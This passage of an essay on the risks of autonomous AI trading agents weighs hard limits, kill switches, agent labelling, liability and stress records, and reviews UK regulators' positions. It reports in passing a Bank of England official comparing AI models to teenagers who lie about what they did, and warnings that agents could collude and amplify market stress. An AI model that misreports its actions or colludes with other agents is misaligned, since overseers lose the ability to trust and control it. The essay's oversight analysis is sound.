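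Hard limits make a mistake about position size less costly, but someone still has to choose the size. An owner who gives the record no credit would never go above $2 million in the example, or $1 million if a failure could wipe out the whole position. That is safe, but it forgoes profit if the system turns out to be good.

Halting an agent can also do harm. The agent still holds its positions, which may keep falling. If the kill switch lets it sell but not buy, its account becomes safer, but the sell-off continues. A market-wide stop would also halt the agents that were supplying liquidity, leaving other sellers with a thin order book, as in the Ford example. The authority operating the switch would face the same problem as the owner of an over-sensitive alarm, with far more money at stake each time it was wrong.

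Halting only AI agents requires a way to recognise them. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them, accountability, and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). If orders carried a reliable label for the agent and its model, an exchange could stop one faulty model without stopping the others.

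### Making somebody pay

Hall also warned in his 2024 speech, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported, that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Breeden likewise insisted in her June speech that a human must be responsible for a model, and compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done, according to 信報財經新聞's Chinese-language report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*.

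In the same speech, Breeden said it was unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. The two positions are compatible, because a manager who can't approve thousands of orders a minute can still be held responsible for the limit, the choice of model and the decision to keep it running.

Liability has an advantage over the other approaches because the people who know the system best choose how much it trades, and no regulator has to judge whether ten episodes are enough. A manager who expects to pay for a failure also has a reason to look for problems with the system before a crash.

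But people can't pay more than they have. If a firm with $5 million of its own money runs a $40 million position and loses half of it, its lenders or clients bear the other $15 million. Foster and Young's argument about deposits applies here too, since a sum large enough to deter reckless managers would also deter good ones. Responsibility can also make managers too cautious. A manager can probably avoid having to explain a loss in a crash by switching off a market-making system at the first sign of trouble, even if the market needs it to keep trading.

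Most owners of retail agents already bear their own losses, but this has not given them better evidence about how their agents will behave. It is also unclear who should pay for harm to others. If 1,000 agents sell the same share and the price collapses, each owner can truthfully say that their agent's sale made almost no difference. The FPC has identified accountability, liability and compensation for automated transactions as unresolved questions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

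### Which people are a fair comparison?

An agent's failure rate is easier to judge when compared with a human trader's, but the result depends on which human. The fairest baseline is whoever or whatever would otherwise handle the same account, under the same limits and through the same episodes. For a bank's market-making system, that is probably the desk it would replace. For a Robinhood customer with $1,700, it is the customer, or an index fund that nobody needs to manage. An agent could be much safer than an excitable day trader and still be a worse choice than the fund.

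Data on people can also make them look better than they are, as the Swiss central bank's own bids probably did in the franc data. Firms tend to dismiss traders after very large losses, so the remaining traders look better than the full group the firm hired, and a fair comparison would include those who left.

Human traders rarely have long stress records either. At two episodes a year, a trader with ten years of experience and no failures has 20 clean episodes. The upper bound on their failure rate per episode is 14%, and the formula used for the agent would allow them about $14 million. Requiring 59 clean episodes from software would hold it to a much stricter standard than human traders, hardly any of whom could meet it.

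Some of that strictness is justified. A firm that hires a trader knows from many earlier careers how people tend to fail, and can use that knowledge as a prior. It knows almost nothing similar about how language models behave in a crash. This argument depends on the firm's ignorance, so it should weaken as evidence accumulates.

Copying is a better reason, and a permanent one. Suppose 1,000 human traders and 1,000 copies of one agent each fail in 10% of episodes, but the humans fail independently and the copies always fail together. Both groups average 100 failures per episode. The number of humans failing almost never exceeds 150, while all 1,000 copies fail in one episode out of ten and none fail in the rest. If traders who fail all sell at once, and the market can absorb 200 of them, the humans will almost never overwhelm it, but the copies will in 10% of episodes. To reduce that to 1%,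 the copies would have to fail a tenth as often as the humans.

The real gap is smaller, because people also react to the same news and sometimes follow the same rules, as investors with portfolio insurance did in 1987, and because copies with different instructions won't all fail together. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy overnight, although a bad update spreads just as fast.

The stricter standard should apply to the total amount that copies of one model trade rather than to each copy, since one agent with $1,700 can do no more damage than one person with $1,700. An owner with a small account can reasonably ask only whether the agent does better than the alternative.

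### Where the authorities stand

British authorities have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In her April letter, Breeden still judged that firms had not adopted agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but she expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

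Later that month, the FPC wrote in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter reports that the committee also wants safeguards to develop alongside the authority and independence that firms give to agents. This is the official position closest to limits that grow with the record, although the committee does not require an agent to earn more authority by getting through crises.

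Most firms haven't yet given agents much authority. Business Quarter reports that in a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of respondents, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. The figures cover financial services in general, so they don't show how many of these agents trade.

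The FCA followed with guidance in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond providing information and start moving money or making investment decisions. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. The requirement depends on what the agent does, so an agent with no record would need the same permission as one with ten clean episodes for the same activity.

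None of Breeden's letter, her speech or the July report's discussion of agentic trading proposes making past performance under stress a condition for trading. The FPC's main question in July was whether regulators could see and contain the combined behaviour of many agents, and a single agent's record can't be used to answer that. The closest rule is the Basel one that bars a trading desk from using its own risk model after more than 12 exceptions in a year. But that rule is based on the accuracy of the model's forecasts, and the desk may keep trading.

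A regulator couldn't require a stress record from the start, because no new agent would have one. It could instead require one for growth, for example by letting all the accounts that use one model hold up to a set total without a record and requiring an audited record before they hold more.
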